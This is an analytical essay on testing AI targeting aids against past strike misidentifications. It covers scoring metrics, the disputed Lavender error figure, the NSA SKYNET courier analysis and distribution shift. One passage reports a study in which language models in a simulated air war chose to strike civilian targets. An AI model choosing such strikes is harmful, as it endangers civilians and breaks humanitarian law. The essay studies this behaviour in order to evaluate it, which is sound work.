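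This is one of the easier tests to build because the right answer isn't in dispute. An evaluator can paint a red crescent on a roof and film it. The requirement is stricter than CNA's version, in which the software only alerts a person. CNA stops at an alert because a marked site can lose its protection, or an armed group can misuse the symbol. These are real legal complications, but they seem a weak reason to let software recommend the attack, since a person who has evidence of misuse can still raise the matter.

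The bigger limitation is that tests based on the three legal emblems (the red cross, red crescent and red crystal) miss many protected people and places. The hospital in Kunduz had flags and a Médecins Sans Frontières logo on its roof, but that logo isn't one of the three. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israeli forces struck in Gaza in April 2024 was visibly marked with the charity's own branding. Just Security notes that systems will have to handle many such logos, so the test images need to include them. Most civilians have no logo at all, so an aid could pass every emblem test and still recommend striking Ahmadi's car or the school in Minab.

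### What two existing benchmarks measure

At least two published benchmarks appear to cover some of this ground. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models know the rules that US forces operate under. The researchers took clauses from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation, and used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to turn them into three-option multiple-choice questions. After filtering out near-duplicates and checking the questions by hand, they had 519 in twelve categories.

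They put the questions to 21 models. The published averages cover 20 of them and range from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Guessing would score about 33 percent. The models rarely refused to answer, and none refused more than nine questions. Most of these models are now well behind the best available, so the scores are mainly of interest for what the questions measure.

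One sample question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits the attack. The correct option is that the harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that forces must take feasible precautions. The question states that the object is a target, so the model doesn't have to identify it. One of the twelve categories is named "Positive Identification and Hostile Intent", but it also tests knowledge of the rule. A model can correctly answer that a target needs verifying and still mistake water for explosives. Johns and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out sensor uncertainty and deception. They also removed questions on which their annotators disagreed. This is reasonable for a test of written rules, but in a test of identification it would remove many of the cases that matter.

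Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied which actions models choose in a simulated air war. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six invented countries over 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Half of these were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and civilian targets. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, split equally between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

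All three models attacked civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so at least once in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 such strikes per simulation, respectively. Six countries, 14 turns and three actions allowed up to 252 choices per simulation, so LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in about 1.4 percent of the available slots. A rare choice therefore becomes likely over a long simulation. The expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These death estimates come from a handful of historical attacks, and Drinkall uses them only to compare models.

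Drinkall warns that a menu so full of strikes may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human group for comparison. The main limitation here, though, is that the menu named each target, so a model that picks "Civilian Hospital" has not misidentified it. In a misidentification, by contrast, the attacker means to hit a military target and is wrong about what it is. Someone could adapt the simulation by replacing the names with evidence, such as a ten-year-old database entry, a recent photograph and an ambiguous intercept. It would then test identification as well as restraint, and the evaluator could tell which had failed.

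### Why car crashes are easier

Developers of driverless cars have a more mature version of this method. In 2021, Waymo published a test based on 72 fatal crashes from a decade in Chandler, Arizona. Engineers reconstructed each crash in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product, but the approach is sound, and using all the suitable crashes from one place and period leaves little room to pick cases that favor the software.

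A mistaken strike is much harder to reconstruct than a car crash. Investigators can use physics to work out what happened in the seconds before a crash from skid marks, bent metal and police measurements, but no similar laws let them infer a man's intentions from the fact that he was carrying a bag. People can also argue for years over whether a man killed in a strike was a fighter, whereas everyone agrees on whether two cars collided.

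A crash simulation can also continue after the software intervenes. If the car brakes half a second sooner, engineers can calculate where it stops. If a targeting aid had flagged the aid group's office in Kabul, what happened next would have depended on whether anyone on the team read the flag and believed it. A strike case can therefore test what a targeting aid would have shown the team, but it can't get nearly as close as a crash reconstruction to testing whether anyone would have died.

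### Two objections

One objection is that tests built from past incidents prepare an aid for past wars rather than future ones. David Deptula, a retired US general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, made a similar point about software for protecting civilians in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. He argued that a war with China would involve thousands of targets a day, and that the important ones would be military sites with no civilians around them, such as deeply buried command posts. Tools designed to follow one man's SUV between houses would be irrelevant in such a war.

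A Just Security article raises a related concern about training data. Car bombs were a central threat in Iraq and Afghanistan, and a model trained on data from those wars might mistake ordinary cars for car bombs elsewhere. In November 2023, an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters in southern Lebanon after the family had loaded jugs of water into a car. Nobody has shown that software selected that car, so the resemblance to the Kabul strike is only suggestive evidence of this problem.

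The objection is partly right, since a set made up entirely of drone footage from counter-insurgency would be poor preparation for a naval war. Evaluators should keep adding recent incidents. But Deptula was speaking before the war with Iran, whose first day had roughly the scale he described, and the error at Minab came from an outdated file, as errors had in Tabqa in 2017 and apparently in Belgrade in 1999. Much the same mistake recurred despite great changes in weapons and tempo, so cases built around such mistakes should stay useful for longer than cases built around a particular kind of vehicle. Failure on an old case is also still informative, because there is little reason to trust an aid with something new if it can't cope with Kabul after five years of public discussion.

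The other objection is that testing lends legitimacy to systems that nobody should use. A company whose product passes a test based on the Kabul strike will advertise the result. Just Security's critique of that strike ended by suggesting that the answer might be fewer strikes rather than more technical fixes, an option that a software test can't assess. The risk is real, since Johns and colleagues propose using their benchmark to screen military purchases, just after cautioning that a high score shows competence only on structured questions.

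But refusing to test these systems wouldn't keep them out of use, since Maven alone already has more than 100,000 users. Without tests, the evidence about them comes from their makers and from investigations of future incidents. The objection applies more strongly to certifying an aid than to testing it, and an evaluator can partly answer it by setting the conditions for failure in advance, publishing the failures and refusing to issue an overall pass. It would also help if the buyer agreed beforehand to withdraw an aid that fails. If no test result could lead to withdrawal, the critics are right, and the evaluator should decline the work.

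## Scoring the tests when real targets are rare and incidents are few

To set the conditions for failure in advance, an evaluator has to choose what to measure. Overall accuracy, the most familiar measure, is a bad choice. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are lawful targets, software that never marks anyone correctly classifies 9,900 people, so it is 99 percent accurate even though it misses all 100 targets.

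### The measures in an invented town

Suppose an aid assesses everyone in this town. It can mark a target (a true positive, or TP), miss a target (a false negative, FN), mark a civilian (a false positive, FP) or leave a civilian unmarked (a true negative, TN). If it marks 90 percent of the targets and leaves 95 percent of the civilians unmarked, the counts are 90 TP, 10 FN, 495 FP and 9,405 TN.

| Measure | Formula | In this town |
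|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of targets that the aid marks | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Specificity: share of civilians that it leaves unmarked | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,405 / 9,900 = 95% |
| False positive rate: share of civilians that it marks | FP / (FP + TN), or 1 − specificity | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
| Positive predictive value: share of marks that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 585 = 15% |

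In a group of 100 targets and 9,900 civilians, an aid that detects 90 percent of targets and has a false positive rate of 5 percent would mark 90 targets and 495 civilians. About 85 percent of the people it marked would be civilians, because civilians outnumber targets 99 to 1. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it would mark 99 civilians, and about 48 percent of its marks would be correct (90 out of 189). For 90 percent to be correct, it could mark only ten civilians, a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent.

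This matters for test sets that pair civilian cases with real threats. On a set of 100 targets and 100 civilians, the same aid would mark 90 targets and five civilians, so 95 percent of its marks would be right. Nothing about the aid has changed. Sensitivity and specificity carry over from the test set to the town if the people in both are alike, but the evaluator has to recalculate the positive predictive value for the real share of targets, *p*:

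positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

Nobody knows *p* in a war, so it is better to give the value for a range of *p*. For this aid, the value is 67 percent if one person in ten is a target, 15 percent if one in 100 is, and under 2 percent if one in 1,000 is.

Many aids give a score rather than a yes or no. The scores are calibrated if about *s* percent of the people with a score of *s* percent are targets. To check this, an evaluator groups similar scores and compares the average score in each group with the share of targets. If an aid gives 200 people a score of about 90 percent and 120 of them are targets, it is overconfident by about 30 percentage points. Calibration isn't enough, since an aid that gave everyone in the town a score of 1 percent would be calibrated but useless. Calibration also depends on the share of targets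 among the people scored. An aid that gave a score of 95 percent to everyone it marked as a target would be calibrated on the half-and-half test set but far too confident in the town.

### The 10 percent attributed to Lavender

The best-known error figure for an AI targeting aid is the 10 percent attributed to Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly rates the residents of Gaza from 1 to 100. The figure comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then approved sweeping use of the system's lists, with very little checking of individual names.

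Because the sample came only from people the system had marked, 90 percent is a positive predictive value. People easily confuse the remaining 10 percent with the false positive rate, the share of civilians wrongly marked, which would be far lower. At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people. If a tenth of those marks were wrong, it wrongly marked 3,700 of roughly 2.3 million residents, a false positive rate of about 0.16 percent. An advocate could therefore use the same result to say that the system spared more than 99.8 percent of civilians as a critic could use to say that one in ten people on the list didn't belong there. The sample can't show how many militants the system missed.

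Even taken at face value, the figure is uncertain. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be about 7 to 14 percent, or 2,600 to 5,200 people out of 37,000.

A larger problem is that it is unclear what the checkers counted as an error. Abraham describes the sample as a check of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere describes the 10 percent as people who did not belong to its military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted such people as correctly marked, and the real error rate would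 be higher than 10 percent.

The check may also have missed cases in which a civilian was carrying a militant's phone. An officer identified as B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. A checker who asks only whether the listed name belongs to a militant would pass such a case.

The threshold also moved, since B. said that on days when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower ratings. *Report reveals Israel used AI to identify thousands of alleged Hamas targets* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) quotes one of the officers as saying that the number of people marked "depends on where you set the bar". People just above a lowered bar are the doubtful ones. Suppose the army checked a list of 20,000 people and found that 10 percent were errors, then lowered the bar and added 17,000 more, half of them wrongly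 (the 20,000 and the half are invented). The list would then contain 10,500 errors, or 28 percent, while everyone still quoted 10 percent. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) explains the same trade-off for face recognition, where a lower threshold gives more false positives and a higher one gives more misses.

The Israeli military disputes the whole description. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It didn't mention the 10 percent figure. In October 2026, responding to the documentary *NAZA*, the military repeated that Lavender assists analysts and that AI has never independently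 selected targets. It added that intelligence staff interviewed for the film usually knew only the early stages of the process (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*).

The last point is a reasonable caution about any testimony from intelligence officers. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept, because Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The speaker said his staff rank the results and set the threshold.

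None of these sources confirms the 10 percent figure. The Guardian's account comes from the same six officers, so it isn't independent. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza, including Lavender, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't provide another error rate. Andersin calls the reporting difficult to verify, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully check it without access to the military's systems. The figure is best treated as several officers' recollection of an internal check whose definition of an error is unknown.

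### Seven couriers among 55 million phones

These tests are hard to score partly because nobody has a large set of people whose status is certain. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed for *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed militants, but no matching group of confirmed civilians, and rates everyone else by how statistically similar they are to the militants.

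The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced the same shortage in 2012, when it searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides on the analysis. The agency had records for seven phones that it believed belonged to couriers, with 80 measures of how each phone moved and communicated. Analysts trained the software on six of these phones and a set of random phones, then checked how highly it scored the seventh. They repeated this until each of the seven had been held back once. To represent innocent people, they used 100,000 random Pakistani phones, assuming that hardly any belonged to couriers.

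The slides give the false alarm rate, or false positive rate, at the setting where the software missed half the couriers. The first method looked for phones with profiles close to the couriers' average and had a false alarm rate of 20 percent. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced it to 0.18 percent. Adding training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" reduced it to 0.008 percent.

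But the agency then ran the software on about 55 million phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent means some 99,000 false alarms. A rate of 0.008 percent still means 4,400. If there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million (an invented figure, and probably a generous one), the better version would find 500 of them, and about 10 percent of the people it flagged would be couriers. If there were 100, the share would fall to about 1 percent.

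Both error rates also rest on very few phones. A false alarm rate of 0.008 percent among 100,000 phones is only eight phones, so the true number of false alarms among 55 million could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The miss rate is much less certain. Missing half of seven couriers means missing three or four, and if it was three, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 82 percent.

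Another of the agency's measures, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse when the agency added the extra training examples. This measure is the average of one divided by each known courier's place in the ranking, so higher is better. The results table shows it falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14 (the copy held by the ACLU, a US civil liberties group, is easier to read). With seven phones, a single one in second place would produce 1/14 even if the other six ranked very low.

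The extra examples had problems too. A phone that appears in a report about couriers doesn't necessarily belong to a courier. The analysts also kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, although travel was one of the things the software was supposed to learn. An expert quoted by SC Magazine called the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

The analysts' best evidence was that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, when chance would predict fewer than one. But this shows only that the scores agreed with the agency's existing suspicions, which could themselves be wrong. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest scorer apparently belonged to an Al Jazeera journalist. A reporter who covers armed groups could easily travel and make calls much as their couriers do. The slide about him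 lists his number in a US database of suspected terrorists, so the agency may have counted his high score as a success.

There is not enough evidence to conclude that this software killed thousands of people, and SC Magazine's article casts doubt on that claim. The slides describe preliminary results, and Popular Science notes that nobody outside the agency knows whether it later refined, dropped or used the method.

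### What 60 faultless answers prove

The recorded incidents are much closer in number to the seven couriers than to the 100,000 random phones. Suppose an aid gets every one of *n* test cases right. If its true error rate were *e*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

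(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *e* the natural logarithm of 1 − *e* is about −*e*. The true error rate could still be 5 percent after 60 cases without an error, or 1 percent after 300.

In the invented town, an aid needed a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent for 90 percent of its marks to be right. Demonstrating that rate would take about 3,000 independent civilian cases with no false marks. Azmat Khan's files contain only 216 credible cases of civilian harm. No collection of past misidentifications will supply 3,000 cases, so an evaluator would have to add many ordinary cases, such as delivery drivers or families filmed on a normal day, whose innocence someone can confirm.

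Past incidents are more useful for finding failures than for proving that failures are rare. If an aid marks Ahmadi's car as a confirmed threat, that one case shows it can make this mistake, but the evaluator learns much less if the aid passes.

Comparing two aids is also hard with few cases. If both fail on the same six cases out of 60 and the second fails on four more, the first has an error rate of 10 percent and the second 17 percent. Only the four cases on which they differ are evidence of which is better. If the aids were equally good, one of them would still do better on all four about one time in eight.

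Making more variants doesn't solve this. The nine Kabul cases all come from one incident, so an aid that understands one version will probably understand most of the others, and an aid that is confused by one will often be confused by several. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of grouping with an effective sample size:

effective cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of variants per incident, and *r* measures how alike the results within an incident are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A set of 300 cases made from 30 incidents, with ten variants each, is equivalent to about 55 independent cases if *r* is 0.5. Even with a perfect score, the aid's true error rate could then be as high as 5.5 percent, compared with 1 percent if all 300 cases were independent. If *r* is 1, the set is equivalent to only 30 independent cases, and the limit rises to 10 percent.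 Running the same variant 20 times shows how consistent the aid is but adds no incidents.

With so few incidents, *r* is hard to estimate, so the cautious choice is to count each incident once and treat it as failed if the aid fails on any required variant. Even the incidents may be related, since the four targets at Tabqa went through the same final review and several other strikes may have come from the same unit with the same habits. The test cases also aren't a random sample of the situations in which people will use the aid, although the 3/*n* rule assumes they are. Nor does the rule account for lower accuracy under new conditions.

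### Weighing a civilian against a missed target

An aid can nearly always mark fewer civilians by missing more targets, so someone has to decide how much worse one error is than the other. Let *w* be the harm of wrongly marking a civilian divided by the harm of missing a target. Marking a person does less expected harm than not marking them only if the probability that they are a target is above *w* / (1 + *w*). If wrongly marking a civilian is nine times as harmful as missing a target, the threshold is 90 percent, and if it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 99 percent.

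The choice between settings often depends little on the exact weight. Suppose a stricter setting in the invented town finds only 60 of the 100 targets but marks ten civilians instead of 495. It misses 30 more targets and marks 485 fewer civilians. The original setting is better only if missing one target is more than 16 times as bad as wrongly marking one civilian. Few people would openly defend that weight, so two people with quite different values could agree on the stricter setting.

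There are good reasons to dislike such arithmetic. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) warn in *Testing the Limits* that turning context-dependent judgements into numerical thresholds can narrow human judgement and steer commanders towards the machine's choice. One officer who used Lavender described the attitude this can produce, saying that even without knowing that the machine was right about a person, "you know that statistically it's fine". This misuses an average, because a 90 percent success rate across a list doesn't verify that any particular person on it is a valid target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which neither the United States nor Israel has ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

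A force that refuses to state a weight still implies one when it chooses a threshold. If it is willing to act on marks with a 90 percent chance of being right, it is treating a wrongly marked civilian as at most nine times as bad as a missed target. If it lowers the threshold to 50 percent, it is treating the two as equal. In Abraham's account, pressure for more targets effectively set the weight. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

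The developer shouldn't set the weight either, since a customer may judge the product by how many targets it finds. Shoker and Dorsey argue that states must show before deployment that their use of these systems is lawful, and that companies should provide the transparency this requires. This suggests that senior officials who answer for civilian deaths should fix the weight in writing, with legal advice, before they see any scores. The evaluator can then report results for that weight and several others, so that outsiders can see how much the choice matters. A weight used to score a test shouldn't be treated as permission to attack a person whom nobody has verified as a target.

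An error rate doesn't show how many errors occur, because that also depends on the number of targets. In the strongly critical essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that accuracy isn't the same as restraint, because better precision in each strike can encourage many more strikes. The Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51 days of the 2014 war, which is about three times as many per day. Even if the share of misidentified targets had fallen by half, the daily number of misidentifications would have risen by about 50 percent. Evaluators should therefore report both the rate and the expected number of wrongly marked civilians at the planned pace of use.

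### Separate scores and declined answers

A single overall score can hide frequent failures on one kind of error. Imagine a set of 100 cases, ten of which involve outdated files like the one at Minab. An aid that gets four of these ten and 88 of the other 90 right scores 92 percent, although it fails on most of the outdated files. The developer could raise the score by improving image detection, or the evaluator could accidentally raise it by adding more image cases.

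Each of the five classes of error therefore needs its own score. Lavender's reported 10 percent error rate, for example, may include a civil defence worker whose calls resemble a militant's, a man who shares a militant's name and nickname, and a militant's brother who has borrowed his phone. A better definition of "militant" would help only with the first. A case that belongs to two classes should count in both.

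Scoring each class separately leaves fewer cases behind each score. If an aid makes no errors in 60 cases, its true overall error rate could still be as high as 5 percent. If those cases are divided equally among five classes, each class has only 12, and its error rate could be as high as about 22 percent. This is a reason to collect more cases for the class that has the fewest, and to publish the uncertainty with each score.

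An evaluator should also test different groups of civilians separately, because an average over the whole population mostly measures performance on easy cases. Most of the NSA's 100,000 random phones presumably belonged to people who lived nothing like couriers. Suppose 1,000 belonged to reporters, drivers and traders who travelled a great deal, and all eight false alarms were among them. Their false positive rate would be 0.8 percent, a hundred times the average.

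Some aids will decline to answer, perhaps because an image is too blurred. Declining differs from answering "not enough evidence", which is correct in the Kabul base case and should earn full marks. If the evaluator leaves declined cases out of the calculation, an aid can improve its score by declining difficult cases. Suppose aid A answers all 100 cases and gets ten wrong, while aid B answers 40 and gets two wrong. B's error rate is 5 percent and A's is 10 percent, but B answered fewer than half the cases. A fairer comparison uses A's 40 most confident answers. If only one of those is wrong, A is more accurate than B when each is scored on 40 answers.

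The evaluator can also use a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus *k* for a wrong one. Answering then raises an aid's expected score only if its chance of being right is above *k* / (1 + *k*), which is 90 percent when *k* is nine. The penalty should be larger for marking a civilian as a target than for missing a target, in line with the weight officials have set.

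When an aid declines to assess a target, the harm depends on what people do next. If the rules forbid an attack until someone has verified the target by other means, declining to assess a civilian is fairly safe. If staff take the lack of a warning as clearance, declining could be as dangerous as a wrong mark. The evaluator should ask the armed force for its written rule before scoring and, if there isn't one, count every declined civilian case as an error.

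## Testing in places, times and conditions the system was not built on

A good score in one set of conditions may not hold in another. In the invented town of 100 lawful targets and 9,900 civilians, the aid marks 90 targets and 495 civilians, so about 15 percent of its marks are right. Suppose a force then uses the aid in a similar town in another country, where its specificity (the share of civilians it leaves unmarked) falls from 95 to 90 percent. It still marks 90 targets but now marks 990 civilians, twice as many as before, and the share of correct marks falls to about 8 percent (90 out of 1,080).

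Researchers call the cause distribution shift, meaning that the conditions a system is used in differ from those it was built and tested on. The extra errors may all fall on one group. Suppose 1,000 of the civilians in the second town have fled there from the fighting, and the aid still wrongly marks only 5 percent of the 8,900 settled residents, or 445 people. The other 545 civilians it marks are then all displaced people, and they make up more than half of that group. The overall specificity of 90 percent would not show this, so each test below needs a separate score for the group with the worst results.

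### What can change

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists three common categories of shift. In covariate shift, the input looks different but the right answer stays the same, as when snow covers a tank. In concept drift, the same input changes meaning, as when a line of loaded cars carries families out of a city instead of fighters into it. In semantic shift, the input includes things the system has no category for. An evaluator can add simulated snow to old images and keep the old labels, but a change in meaning requires new labels from people who know the place.

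A new region brings different clothing, vehicles and work. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which autonomous drones kill civilians because a traditional clothing pattern triggers an error. The testers had included typical regional clothing but hadn't tried the one angle from which the error occurs. Ordinary work can also cause errors. A model trained where white sacks often held bomb ingredients might repeat the mistake made at the cotton gin near Raqqa. Language varies too, and *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) warns against using software tuned to one dialect of Arabic to assess social movements across the Middle East.

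Places also change over time, as the school in Minab did. Sensors, weather and seasons change how a place looks even when its use stays the same.

War also changes how people behave. Families who flee together may load their cars at night, drive in convoy and shelter in empty buildings. An aid trained on peacetime movements could treat this as abnormal, and one trained on an earlier war could associate it with armed groups, much as the drone crew in Uruzgan did when watching three vehicles. Probasco and colleagues point to civilian models that had predicted shopping and traffic well but began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

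Armed groups also try to deceive the software. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Software can also fail in unexpected ways, which gives an enemy more to exploit. Kwik cites an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a cat and image classifiers labelled it an elephant. The response to deception may endanger civilians more than the deception itself. If fighters disguise themselves as farmers and a developer retrains the aid to catch them, the aid may mark more real farmers as targets.

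### Recognisers that failed outside their training conditions

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the recogniser first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time. Simpson said the recogniser's own estimate of its accuracy had been 90 percent, and he blamed the training data.

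The gap is large, but the published account doesn't report the number of test images or the score under the original conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the result can't show which of them caused the failure. An evaluator would have to change them one at a time to find out.

Maven's detection software has had similar trouble. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

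Terrain also affected accuracy. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the 2026 book on Maven, told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in deserts fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the largely green Philippines. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how staff gathered new satellite images and pressed their suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight. The scores eventually recovered.

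These figures all come from Bloomberg or its reporter. None of the accounts defines accuracy, gives a false positive rate, or includes results for human analysts in the same bad weather, who might also have done badly. The detectors have probably improved since, though Manson said in 2026 that accuracy on Chinese ships was still disappointing despite an enormous amount of new data, and that a drop of sea spray on a boat's only camera could disrupt tracking.

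### Leaving out a conflict

To measure the effect of an unfamiliar war before an aid is in one, an evaluator can hide a past war from it. The test has four steps:

1. The evaluator groups the training material and test cases by conflict, for example Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, Somalia, and Yemen.
2. The developer trains one version of the aid with nothing from Somalia, and the evaluator runs it on the Somali cases.
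3. The developer trains another version on the same amount of material, some of it from Somalia but from different incidents, and the evaluator runs it on the same Somali cases.
4. They repeat this for each of the other conflicts.

The evaluator keeps the test cases, the model's design and the amount of training material fixed, then compares the two versions' sensitivity and false positive rates for each class of error and each group of civilians.

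Testing both versions of the aid on the same cases is more work than comparing the aid's score on Somalia with its score on Afghanistan, but it avoids the problem that the Somali cases might be harder. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, gives the example of counting wheat heads in pictures. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to count even for a model trained on pictures from those regions.

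Conflicts differ in date as well as place. *OT on the Map* (2026) separates place from date by using only satellite images from 2016 and 2017 and dividing them among 25 countries or regions. It doesn't group them by continent because places within a continent vary so much. Places within a war also vary, so a model that works in Kabul may fail in an Afghan mountain village.

This design requires the developer's help, because an outside evaluator can't retrain a finished product. It also doesn't work well for language models, because their training data may already include accounts of the hidden conflict. Testing them requires unpublished cases or events from after their training data ends.

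### Testing on later years

Another design is to train the aid on earlier years and test it on later ones. The best-documented example uses the Functional Map of the World, or FMoW, a collection of satellite images from more than 200 countries. The task is to assign each image to one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or an educational institution. *WILDS* trained a model on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, then tested it on images of other places, some from the same period and some from 2016 to 2018. It also trained a version on the same number of images, half of them from 2013 to 2018.

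| Training images | Test images | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2013 | 2002–2013 | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| 2002–2013 | 2016–2018 | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| Half 2002–2013, half 2013–2018 | 2016–2018 | 57.4% | 48.6% |

Average accuracy fell by less than seven points, but in Africa it fell from 69.1 to 32.3 percent. Every other region stayed above 55 percent. Africa had been one of the two best regions in the earlier period, so a test on those years would not have revealed the problem. Training on the newer images recovered about 16 points in the worst region, which suggests that much of the loss came from unfamiliar conditions and that recent local data can repair part of it.

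The loss can also grow with time. In the same experiment, average accuracy on images from 2017, the last year tested, was only 48.1 percent. *Wild-Time* (2022) divided FMoW differently and found a smaller average drop, from 58.1 to 54.1 percent, but accuracy again declined as the test images got further from the training years. An evaluator should therefore report a score for each year after the training period, because a single figure for the whole period can't show how soon the aid needs new data.

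*WILDS* also tried three training methods designed for such shifts, and none did better than ordinary training in the worst region. More recently, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, train a separate classifier for each familiar set of conditions. When their software receives unlabelled images from a new place, it gives more weight to the classifiers from the most similar conditions, which improved accuracy on FMoW. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports gains in FMoW's worst region from further training of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Without that training, CLIP's results were consistently low.

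Test cases can be divided in ways other than by continent, and the group on which a model performs worst may span several continents. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) uses only earlier images to estimate how badly a model could do on its hardest subpopulation, so it can give a warning before any later images exist.

When groups are small, the worst group's error rate can be high by chance. Suppose an aid has a true error rate of 10 percent in each of five groups, and the evaluator has 12 cases for each. There is a 44 percent chance that at least one group will show three or more errors, an apparent rate of 25 percent or higher. The evaluator should collect more cases for any group with a high apparent rate before concluding that the aid performs worse on it.

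### Degrading the input

An evaluator can simulate bad weather and poor sensors by taking images whose correct labels are known, adding cloud, blur, shadow or noise in graded steps, and asking the aid the same question each time. Nothing else changes between steps. The evaluator records the aid's accuracy, false positive rate and stated confidence at each step.

Detection of small people, such as children, should be scored separately because a blur that leaves a truck recognisable can make a child impossible to see in the image. An average score will hide this if most of the test objects are trucks.

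The degradations should resemble real conditions. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a language model to propose suitable degradations for six fields. For satellite images, it suggested synthetic shadows to imitate changes in sunlight. Where they exist, real pairs of images of the same place on a clear day and a hazy one are better than simulated ones.

Lehmann and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test of this kind. They took 16 image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers that a simple classifier can use, and degraded the images while keeping the encoders and classifiers unchanged. Every encoder lost accuracy. At the heaviest level of simulated cloud, average accuracy on the classification tasks fell to 15 percent.

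The encoders' confidence didn't fall as much as their accuracy. On two of the data sets, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about two percentage points for clean images. At the third level of cloud, it reached 44 points for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 25 for those trained on ordinary photographs. Two common corrections for overconfidence did not fix this. A third roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

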